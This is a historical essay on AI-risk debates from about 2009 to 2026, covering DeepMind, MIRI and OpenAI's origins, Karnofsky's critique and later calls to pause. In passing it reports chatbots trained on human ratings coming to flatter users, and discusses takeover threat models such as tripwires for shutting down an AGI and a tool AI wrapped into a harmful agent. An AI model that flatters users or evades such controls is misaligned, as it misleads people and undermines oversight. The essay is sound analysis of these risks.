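Goertzel also lost some of the audience by mentioning that he strongly suspected precognition and extrasensory perception were real. One reader wondered whether to become less confident that AI would improve itself rapidly, because Goertzel believed that too. This was the effect multifoliaterose had described two years earlier, except that here a promoter of AGI was damaging the credibility of an idea he shared with the people who feared AGI.

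In May Muehlhauser said that they had reached diminishing returns, and he let Goertzel have the last word. Goertzel observed that SIAI's people had strong intuitions but could defend only weak conclusions, such as that superhuman AGI "might plausibly kill everyone". He said the same was true of himself, since he felt sure that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could rationally defend only the claim that this seemed plausible. Neither man had changed his mind about the danger, though each had conceded that he could not prove his case. Goertzel was still making his in 2025, when he wrote a rebuttal of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

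He thought the stalemate favoured him. In a democracy, he wrote, a rough intuition is enough to start a project, but anyone who wants to stop other people's work needs either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This was accurate about politics, and it explains why builders could carry on while the argument remained unsettled, but it is a poor rule for a project that both men agreed might kill people who had no say in it. Muehlhauser had not asked for a ban. Later that month Karnofsky published his long critique of SIAI, in which he questioned whether anyone should fund the warnings at all.

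## 2009 to 2015: from forum posts to DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI

By May 2012, when Goertzel and Muehlhauser gave up their debate, Shane Legg and two partners had been running an AGI company for about two years. Legg knew both camps, having worked for Goertzel at Webmind and argued with Yudkowsky on the AGI list and in the comments on Yudkowsky's blog posts. In 2008 he finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Hutter, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate gave him a $10,000 prize.

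Legg's timetable owed more to Kurzweil. He told TIME in 2023 that more than twenty years earlier, as a software engineer who had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had first estimated a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university.

### Legg's plan for safe AGI

In August 2009 Legg published a blog post called "Funding safe AGI". He wrote that, from the outside, SIAI seemed to think AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct system, had any hope of being safe. Legg thought that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organization, "a kind of AGI VC company", which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. It would also develop general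 ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organization would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

This dealt with the objection he had put to Yudkowsky a year before, that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. The weak point is the rule for dropping teams. If two teams are equally good and one spends a third of its time on safety, that team will have less to show, and a backer who judges by progress will drop it. Legg's organization could count safety work as progress, but then it would need a way to measure that work. The plan also relies on the parent recognising serious progress in time and still being in charge of the team when that happens.

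On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) recounts in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the last of Legg's 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario". Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and be allowed to run their programs on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. A program that was almost human-level on a desktop might then suddenly become superintelligent. Legg's last point was that there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then.

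Much of this forecast was correct. The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test did so in 2022, deep networks became the basis of nearly all advanced AI, and there was no practical theory of Friendliness. But the systems that came closest to AGI learned mainly by predicting text and owed little to studies of the brain's reward system. They also improved over a series of releases rather than overnight.

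The talk makes Legg's August plan look more worrying. He wanted to apply ideas about safety once a team was getting close to AGI, and he now predicted that nobody would have a usable theory by then. He could have answered that a real design would make the theory easier to find. Wood considered two other responses but did not mention the one Legg chose, which was to join the race. Wood thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI into Friendly AI, because they worked independently in many countries, and reckless to hope that AGI would take longer.

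In 2011 XiXiDu, the donor who had pressed SIAI for its evidence, sent Legg questions for a series of interviews with experts. Legg gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching that level, he wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. With seven billion people then alive, even a 5 per cent chance of extinction meant 350 million expected deaths. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered disease a close second.

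Goertzel had declined to estimate the danger, and Legg's range was so wide that it was barely an estimate. Legg also agreed with Goertzel about the order of work. Asked whether people should solve safety before AGI, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", since nobody yet agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. A LessWrong reader replied that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, and that researchers could study a class of designs and verify that it was safe before exploring it. SIAI's programme was similar, but SIAI had not found such a class.

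Legg also worried about publicity, but his reason differed from those More and Bailey had given in 2000. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but called greater awareness a "double edged sword". By the time mainstream researchers became concerned, he said, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

XiXiDu introduced Legg as a researcher who worked on AIXI with Hutter, but did not mention that Legg had co-founded an AGI company the year before.

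### DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. They planned to build AGI and then use it to solve humanity's other problems.

DeepMind's founders needed a rich backer, and Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe how they found one in *Ego, fear and money*. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Peter Thiel, and hoped to interest him by talking about chess. Yudkowsky introduced them at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), making Thiel DeepMind's first major investor. Tallinn invested only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He has objected to accounts that say he and Thiel funded it from the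 start.

Yudkowsky's introduction is the clearest documented link between SIAI and DeepMind. It is a strange one, because he had told Goertzel that everybody would die if a project like Novamente succeeded. But an introduction took little effort, and he may have thought DeepMind as unlikely to succeed as Goertzel's project. Thiel's support for both organizations is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems. In 2012, Karnofsky looked for public statements in which Thiel agreed with SIAI's specific views and found none. He suspected that Thiel supported SIAI because of the Summits, or to encourage ambitious technology in general. Somebody with those motives could easily fund both DeepMind and an organization that warned about projects like it.

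The founders believed they were especially well placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman told the reporters he saw no contradiction in this. He said the goal was to reduce the harms of such technologies, "not to eliminate them or pause their development". SIAI had reasoned similarly when it planned to build the first Friendly AI itself, but unlike the founders, it would not start building until it had a theory.

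DeepMind's early research came more from Legg's work with Hutter than from Goertzel. At Birkbeck, Legg had described a simplified version of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses and Pac-Man without any built-in strategy. In 2011 he told XiXiDu that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and "transfer understanding across games". DeepMind then built a system that learned Atari games such as Breakout and Space Invaders from the images on the screen, using a deep neural network rather than AIXI. It learned each game separately, so it met only the first half of Legg's condition. Goertzel had also wanted his young AIs to learn in virtual worlds, but nothing suggests that DeepMind took its methods from Novamente.

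Inside the company, Legg talked openly about the dangers of AGI. He told TIME that he often raised with job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might pose, to "see how they react to it", because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. This was honest, and few employers would tell applicants as much. But Legg says he was testing whether they could think comfortably about things far beyond current technology. Applicants who were frightened enough would presumably have gone elsewhere, so the company would have hired people who had heard the warning and still wanted the job.

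Hassabis used the danger of AI to interest an investor. He met Elon Musk at a conference about two years after the meeting with Thiel, and later visited him at his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Yudkowsky had used much the same idea to raise money for a charity that was not building anything yet.

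### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. He changed his mind after the autumn of 2012, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned themselves to the big technology companies. DeepMind bid but dropped out early, and Google won with $44 million. An independent company could not expect to keep its researchers when larger companies were paying such prices.

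Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it built. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept the conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in 2014 for $650 million.

On this account the founders gave something up for their principles, which is better evidence of concern than anything they said. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, gives another reason why Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down, which is that Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both reasons may be true, but the second would have appealed to any ambitious scientist, even one who worried little about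 extinction.

The board first met on 14 August 2015, over a year after the sale, in a conference room at SpaceX. Its members could advise Google, but Google owned the laboratory, the computers and the research. Legg's 2009 plan had depended on a parent organization whose purpose was to keep AGI safe, but Google's purpose was to make money.

Legg stayed and led the technical safety team. Hutter, his old supervisor, joined DeepMind in 2019. In 2023 Legg gave a 70 per cent chance that he and others would solve the safety problem by 2028, which was far more hopeful than his Halloween talk. He still gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by then.

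### GiveWell looks at SIAI

SIAI was also trying to win over outsiders. GiveWell (2010) had said that the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but that SIAI was not a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2011 Tallinn tried to change Karnofsky's mind. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster at more than 10 per cent. He said this made him think like someone with a terminal disease who is looking for a cure, and he also compared the problem to a bomb that somebody had to defuse.

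Tallinn admitted that he knew little of SIAI's research. He thought its main contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem, which many AI developers he spoke to had not noticed. He quoted Moshe Looks, then the lead AGI developer at Google, who had told a conference that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". Looks had earlier written about Novamente with Goertzel, so he too was a builder from the same small circle. Tallinn also wanted SIAI to make practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI when it behaved oddly.

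Karnofsky replied that this was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. He wanted SIAI to produce something useful along the way, perhaps in speech recognition or translation, both to earn money and to test whether its people were as capable as they thought. Tallinn answered that nobody requires a cure for a fatal illness to have commercial by-products, though he agreed that selling products made sense for an AGI start-up. Karnofsky had the better argument, because even a patient with a fatal illness has reason to ask whether his doctors have ever cured anything.

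They spent most of the following weeks arguing by email over Karnofsky's idea of an AGI that worked like Google Maps. It would find out what the user wanted, predict the result of each possible action, and display the best one with an explanation. The user could change the request, follow the advice or ignore it. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way, and that SIAI had assumed an AGI would carry out its plans itself.

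Tallinn objected that only one step separated the two. Anybody could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the machine for the data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sent it. Karnofsky granted that such a program would probably work. But he thought a greedy owner was a more likely problem, and that research on Friendliness would not stop such an owner, who would not use it. Tallinn then asked whether rival owners would be under pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed but did not think it mattered much, since the first reckless owner would probably win at once.

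Each of them predicted part of what happened. The first widely used general systems were chatbots that answered questions, as Karnofsky expected. Their makers then connected them to web browsers and programming tools and let them act on their own for hours, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice. Karnofsky was wrong about how such machines would come about. He argued that useful superhuman programs, such as those that play chess, were nearly always "written by humans" and had not taught themselves from the rules of a game. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to beat the best chess programs, starting with only the rules.

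### The 2012 critique

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) published his conclusions in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that SIAI was a poor use of money and that its work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it.

Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that SIAI had a formal argument that its AGI was Friendly, that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it, and that SIAI then switched the AGI on. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent and called SIAI's plan "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He had no tight argument for the figure, but quoted a comment by Wei Dai that drew on the history of cryptography. Cryptographers had been proving systems secure for decades, and still found that a proof was wrong or that it had defined security wrongly. SIAI would not have decades to learn from its mistakes.

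Karnofsky's complaint was nearly the reverse of Goertzel's. Goertzel thought SIAI exaggerated the danger of building an AGI without a proof, while Karnofsky thought it underestimated the danger of building one with a proof. Karnofsky's remedy was the tool he had described to Tallinn, which people could use to test safety ideas before giving any machine the power to act. But displaying a plan's consequences is harder than he suggested. A plan to cure a disease might have a million consequences, and a useful summary has to pick out the few that the user would object to. A machine can't do that reliably without already having a good deal of information about human values.

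His other main argument, to which he again gave a probability above 90 per cent, was that SIAI's idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant. Programmers judged Siri's intelligence by whether it was helpful, so a machine's abilities and its good behaviour might develop together. Chatbot developers have indeed used the same human ratings to train both, though training on those ratings also led the chatbots to flatter users.

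Karnofsky's most damaging criticisms were of SIAI as an organization. He had read most of its enormous output without finding a clear answer to his objections. SIAI claimed unusual insight into rationality, but its staff had few of the achievements one would expect from people with such insight. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from SIAI, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and SIAI had never properly explained what happened. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to save their money until a better organization appeared.

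Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past incompetence, or mistaken for reasons SIAI had never clearly explained in writing. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he promised "comprehensive changes". The critique became LessWrong's most upvoted article up to that point, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

### From SIAI to MIRI

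The changes mostly narrowed SIAI's work. A separate group, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the training in clear thinking. At the end of 2012 SIAI handed the Summit and the name "Singularity" to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had helped to found. In January 2013 SIAI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematics.

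The new name dropped the word "Singularity", which Kurzweil had made famous for a more optimistic idea. When MIRI gave up the Summit, it lost its largest audience and the event through which DeepMind had found Thiel. Muehlhauser said technical work attracted cleverer people than strategy research did and impressed academics more.

In October 2013 he and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, to explain themselves. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records part of the discussion. Yudkowsky summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it", since civilization was not handling the problem by itself. He had never had much hope that MIRI could hand a future AGI project a set of results that would make its machine safe. He thought MIRI could help only a project that had worked from the ground up with "a reasonable level of concern",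 by which he meant far more than any existing project showed.

By that standard, a company that planned to add safety when it got close to AGI had already failed. This was Legg's plan in 2009, though nobody in the surviving discussion mentions DeepMind. Steinhardt thought the choice was less stark. He said that the more technical safety work researchers did in advance, the later a builder could add safety. Builders who started with safety in mind would need less of that work, but somebody would have to persuade them to start that way. That meant more outreach, and MIRI had just given up most of its own.

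Amodei asked about a visual module that Google might build within ten or twenty years, one that learned from data and that nobody fully understood. He doubted that using it would make an AI dangerous, because the AI could learn the module's limits. Yudkowsky was mostly willing to accept such a module if it only supplied beliefs about the world and its learning method was well understood. He was nervous about learned modules that chose actions, and more nervous about ones that chose how the AI should change itself.

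When Steinhardt pressed him on testing, Yudkowsky accepted that if a thousand draws from a barrel have gone well, the next has less than about a one in a thousand chance of failing, provided that every draw is independent and from the same barrel. But he did not think a superintelligence was another draw from that barrel. It would be able to do things that no earlier version could, and the tests would provide little evidence about them. He doubted that statistical testing could make anyone even 90 per cent confident. His 2003 example of a selfish AI had rested on the same point, but the argument no longer needed the AI to be selfish. It has held up fairly well as a warning about tests, but it was a poor guide to how people would build AI. MIRI chose not to work on machine learning, although Muehlhauser said in the same meeting that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge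 of machine learning".

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) put MIRI's budget at about $1 million a year. Google had paid about $650 million for DeepMind.

### OpenAI

Musk had made money on DeepMind, but he lost any influence over it when Google bought it. In Mallaby's account, as the LessWrong *Book review* summarises it, Musk tried to buy the company himself and turned against Hassabis when DeepMind chose Google. Musk may have helped cause the sale by boasting about his investment to Google co-founder Larry Page. In January 2015, after a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, Musk gave $10 million for research on the risks of AI.

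On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. His email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn as much as they could at a start-up. Musk replied that it was "Probably worth a conversation".

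Yudkowsky had also argued that somebody would build AGI anyway, so the right people should do it. For him, that meant a team with a theory of Friendliness. Altman made the same argument in this message but asked only that the team not be Google.

He also left out the effect of adding a competitor. Suppose Google alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A more careful laboratory with a 10 per cent chance, and even odds of finishing first, would lower the overall risk to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both hurry and adds ten points to each figure, the overall risk becomes 25 per cent, and leaving Google alone would have been safer. Nobody knew the real numbers, and whether a second laboratory reduces the risk depends on how much the race itself adds.

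In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The Tech Emails Files quotes its mission as "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". A small team would do the work, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would govern it. Altman had also been preparing an open letter in favour of regulation. According to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, his advice was to "wait for this to get going" and only then release the letter, with a message that starting the laboratory had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

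Hibbard and Wei Dai had each urged SIAI to prioritize warning the public over building AI. Altman planned to build first and call for rules once he was already in the business. He may have been right that people would pay more attention to him then, but his plan also meant that any rules would come after his own project had started.

Metz and colleagues give more weight to a quarrel in July, at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. Page said that people would merge with machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete, and that the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later described the insult as "the last straw". But Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan on 24 June, so the quarrel can only have strengthened a decision he had largely made. Page's opinions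 would have been familiar to any reader of the Extropians list, but he could have picked them up in many places, and there is no evidence that he got them from the list.

A better-documented route runs through Bostrom, an old Extropian whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* points out that Musk and Altman both read the book and each met Bostrom in 2015. So OpenAI's founders knew the main arguments about machines with bad goals. Yet in the surviving emails they worry most about who will own the machine, a fear that Joy and Hibbard had shared and Yudkowsky had thought irrelevant.

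OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit organization. Musk had doubts about that structure. In a November email, which OpenAI published years later when he was suing it, he suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would "probably" be better. Co-founder Greg Brockman hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to get people talking about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". That neutrality was hard to reconcile with a plan to build the first AGI. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. Three days after the first of those complaints, Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years.

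In September 2017, when Musk was trying to take control of OpenAI, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", as Internal Tech Emails records. Sutskever said that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear of Hassabis, and that for the same reason they did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* mistakenly credits the remark about Hassabis to Musk.

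## 2015 to 2026: how institutions have talked about danger since

In January 2015, Sutskever, Musk and Hassabis posed for the same group photograph at a conference in Puerto Rico. Less than three years later, Sutskever told Musk that he shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had organised the conference through his new Future of Life Institute. About 80 people attended, and most of the others were academics and people from industry who had probably never read SL4.

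### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Many veterans of the lists attended the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, including Yudkowsky, Hibbard, Hanson, Sandberg and Vinge, and Tallinn helped to fund it. DeepMind's three founders sat on the organising committee with Horvitz and Selman, who had led the Asilomar panel in 2009. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) states that journalists were excluded and that participants could not share one another's remarks without permission. The organisers were following the Chatham House Rule, an old convention among diplomats and think tanks. The first Extropians had made each other a similar promise, but nothing suggests that the organisers took the rule from the lists.

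SL4's subscribers were expected to take the Singularity as their starting point. The Puerto Rico conference spent one afternoon on the idea, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its other sessions were about jobs, the law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0*, in a passage that SuperSummary quotes, that his aim was to move people "from worrying to working", and away from "bickering about how worried to be".

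This set aside the question that Goertzel and SIAI had argued over for years. People who put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both support research on making AI reliable. They would probably disagree about whether companies should keep building AI in the meantime, but the programme had no session on that subject.

The open letter that came out of the meeting was just as careful, and did not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that the letter had more than 70 signatures on 11 January. It later gained more than 11,000. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signers hoped that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and called for research on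 how to get such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Their plainest demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

That wording allowed Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and a frequent critic of talk about extinction, to sign beside Yudkowsky. It also allowed Goertzel to sign, after he had spent years asking SIAI to prove the Scary Idea or drop it. Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Hibbard, Legg, Sandberg and Bostrom all signed, and they had argued about the danger on the lists years before. But the signers named only one earlier effort, the Asilomar panel, so anyone who read only the text would think the concern had started inside the profession.

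Tegmark was more worried than the letter suggests. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) compared humanity to ants whose hill is where somebody wants to build a hydroelectric dam. He also complained that the media had taken less than a day to call the letter "apocalyptic". The letter probably satisfies Yudkowsky's 2000 rule that a short version must not feel like a lie to someone who later reads the full one. Still, someone who went on to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* might be surprised by how much the letter's word "pitfalls" covered. There is no sign that Tegmark knew of the rule.

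### From "Friendly" to "aligned"

MIRI was also looking for milder words. In *Some alternatives to “Friendly AI”*, Muehlhauser (2014) worried that the old name made people think of C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, and sounded "a bit whimsical for a serious research program". He thought "high-assurance AGI" promised too much and "ethical AGI" sounded too much like philosophy. A friend had warned him that "safe AGI" would make AI researchers ask whether he considered their own work unsafe, but he had never heard anyone react that way. He settled on "AGI safety" as the name he disliked least.

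Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote one long reply, since Muehlhauser's response forgives the writer for having picked "Friendly AI". In the reply, Yudkowsky calls "safe" a "technophobic codeword". He explained that most of MIRI's supporters loved technology and had watched campaigners use the word against nuclear power and genetically modified food. To these supporters, it meant spending "infinite money on infinitesimal risks". More and Bailey had understood Joy in much the same way in 2000. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI now needed brilliant researchers more than technophiles, and that plenty of scientists worked happily in computer security without promising perfect security. A commenter he calls Toby, probably the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, said that he could never use "Friendly AI" with the British government.

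MIRI changed its vocabulary partly because it had stopped writing for the kind of people who read the Extropians list. It adopted "alignment" during its search for new terms. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, suggested the word to MIRI in 2014, and that December MIRI called a system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. By July 2016, MIRI was using the word to mean "aligned with the interests of the operators".

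A Friendly AI was supposed to be good for humanity, but an AI aligned with its operators may be good only for them, as Hibbard had feared in 2003. This narrower meaning of alignment suited companies, which could promise it to customers without first working out what humanity wants. The term is one of the clearest things the companies inherited from the lists. A LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces nearly every current use of "AI alignment" at least partly to MIRI, including its use at OpenAI. Shapiro and Shachter had written about "value alignment" in 2002, but few people cited them.

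Governments preferred "safety" for a while. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name that year.

### Why so few people asked to slow down

None of the new names implied that anybody should stop building AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace tried to explain why the people around her hardly ever suggested it. Grace had worked at MIRI, and said that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other early thinkers had persuaded her to worry about AI. She summed up the history in a comic dialogue. Some people decide that AI might kill everyone, so they set out to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" to prevent it. After fifteen years they give up because it is too hard. When somebody asks whether they should try to stop the dangerous AI instead, they object that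 this "would involve coordinating numerous people".

Subscribers to the Extropians list or SL4 would have recognised most of the reasons she collected. One was that if careful people slowed down, reckless ones would get there first. Another was that regulators did not understand AI and the public never would. People who loved technology also hated to sound like Luddites, and some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying.

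A newer reason was that AI safety researchers now had friends at the AI companies and wanted those companies to listen to them, so calling for slower progress felt like "defecting" against allies. Grace quoted Yudkowsky on the worry that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories, and she agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Safety researchers had been less polite on the lists, before there were laboratories worth influencing. Yudkowsky had said publicly that everyone would die if Goertzel's project succeeded, and he lost little by it because Goertzel had almost nothing that SIAI needed.

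Grace answered that calling for caution betrays nobody, since AI researchers do not want to die either and have no right to endanger everyone else. She added that people slow down valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Almost nobody tries to clone humans. Grace used the bans on cloning as evidence that restraint is possible, while More had cited them in 2000 as a reason for alarm. The vaccine example supports both views, since it shows that governments can hold a technology back for decades and that people may die as a result.

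She then used game theory to question whether AI was really an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. If there is no danger, each player should always build. A player who builds gains 9 if the other holds back, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other builds too.

Now suppose that building has an even chance of destroying everything, whether one player builds or both do. Building alone is worth −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 each player gets if both hold back. But if the other player builds, joining him is worth −6 on average and holding back is worth −10. Each player should therefore do whatever he expects the other to do. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent a selfish player always builds,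 and above 90 per cent he never does.

Grace made up the numbers, and realistic ones could change the thresholds a lot. But the game shows what was wrong with Altman's 2015 argument to Musk for building AI before Google did. If each player builds only because he expects the other to, they may both be racing for no reason.

The game turns out worse when the players think the danger is smaller. At 10 per cent both build and each ends up with −2, although both could have had 0. They need an agreement and somebody to enforce it, not a clearer explanation of the danger, which they already understand. Many of the people Grace was arguing with did not trust governments to enforce such an agreement, and some still don't. A commenter under *We can prevent progress* had "no faith whatsoever" that American rules would spare research on safety, and compared the government's conduct unfavourably with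 Anthropic's. Yudkowsky had objected to Hibbard's regulations on similar grounds in 2003.

### From one sentence to a ban

OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace published her essay, and the taboo did not last much longer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked only for research in 2015, called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems. In TIME that month, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. If a country refused to join, he wrote, others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in a book extract in *williamkiely's Shortform*). In 2000 he had advised Singularitarians to be ready to move to Australia or China if the United States restricted AI.

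Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement, which Meyer (2023) quotes in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with Hinton and several hundred others. *AI 14*, a weekly newsletter, noted that "no one laughed" when somebody raised the question at the White House this time.

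The 2015 letter avoided the word "extinction", but the 2023 statement used it, and people building the most powerful systems signed. The statement did not call for any specific action. Making the risk of extinction a priority could mean stopping, writing regulations, or trying to reach AGI before somebody less careful does, so company heads who had no intention of pausing could sign it honestly.

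MIRI shifted its efforts to politics and publicity during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024, partly because its research had failed to produce a solution and partly because the public had reacted better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) told its supporters that a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. It had $16 million in reserve but did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its political and publicity work.

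MIRI has come to agree with much of what Hibbard and Wei Dai urged on it twenty years earlier, including Wei Dai's idea of raising human intelligence first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, now think that people should make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by uploading, and leave AI alignment to their cleverer successors. But MIRI also says that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built a superintelligence.

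In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, that training can give a system goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligence pursuing such goals would kill people as a side effect. In 2010 Goertzel had asked SIAI for a single document setting out the full argument for the Scary Idea. The book, written for the general public, is probably the closest thing to it.

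The authors want an international treaty, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Eight of those chips perform roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, only about ten times the limit in the draft law that Hibbard sent Yudkowsky in 2003 and that Yudkowsky dismissed within two hours.

The following month the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that has since gained more than 134,000 signatures. The signers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". In their quarrel, Yudkowsky had insisted on something like the first condition and Hibbard on something like the second. Combining them is sensible, because the public can then refuse the risk without having to judge the engineering.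 The statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and how many would have to agree. No document traces the two conditions to SL4, though Hibbard and Yudkowsky both attended the institute's first conference.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, worked out a delay in much more detail. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called their scenario, *AI 2040*, a recommendation and "*not* a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Governments make all AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and accept "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other.

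The openness is surprising because SIAI kept its research private for fear of speeding up AGI, while Goertzel gave his code away. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Axios for *First look* that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", meaning the numbers that make up a trained system. If everyone can see each other's work, nobody has to race against an imagined secret project. But a country outside the agreement could also read the research.

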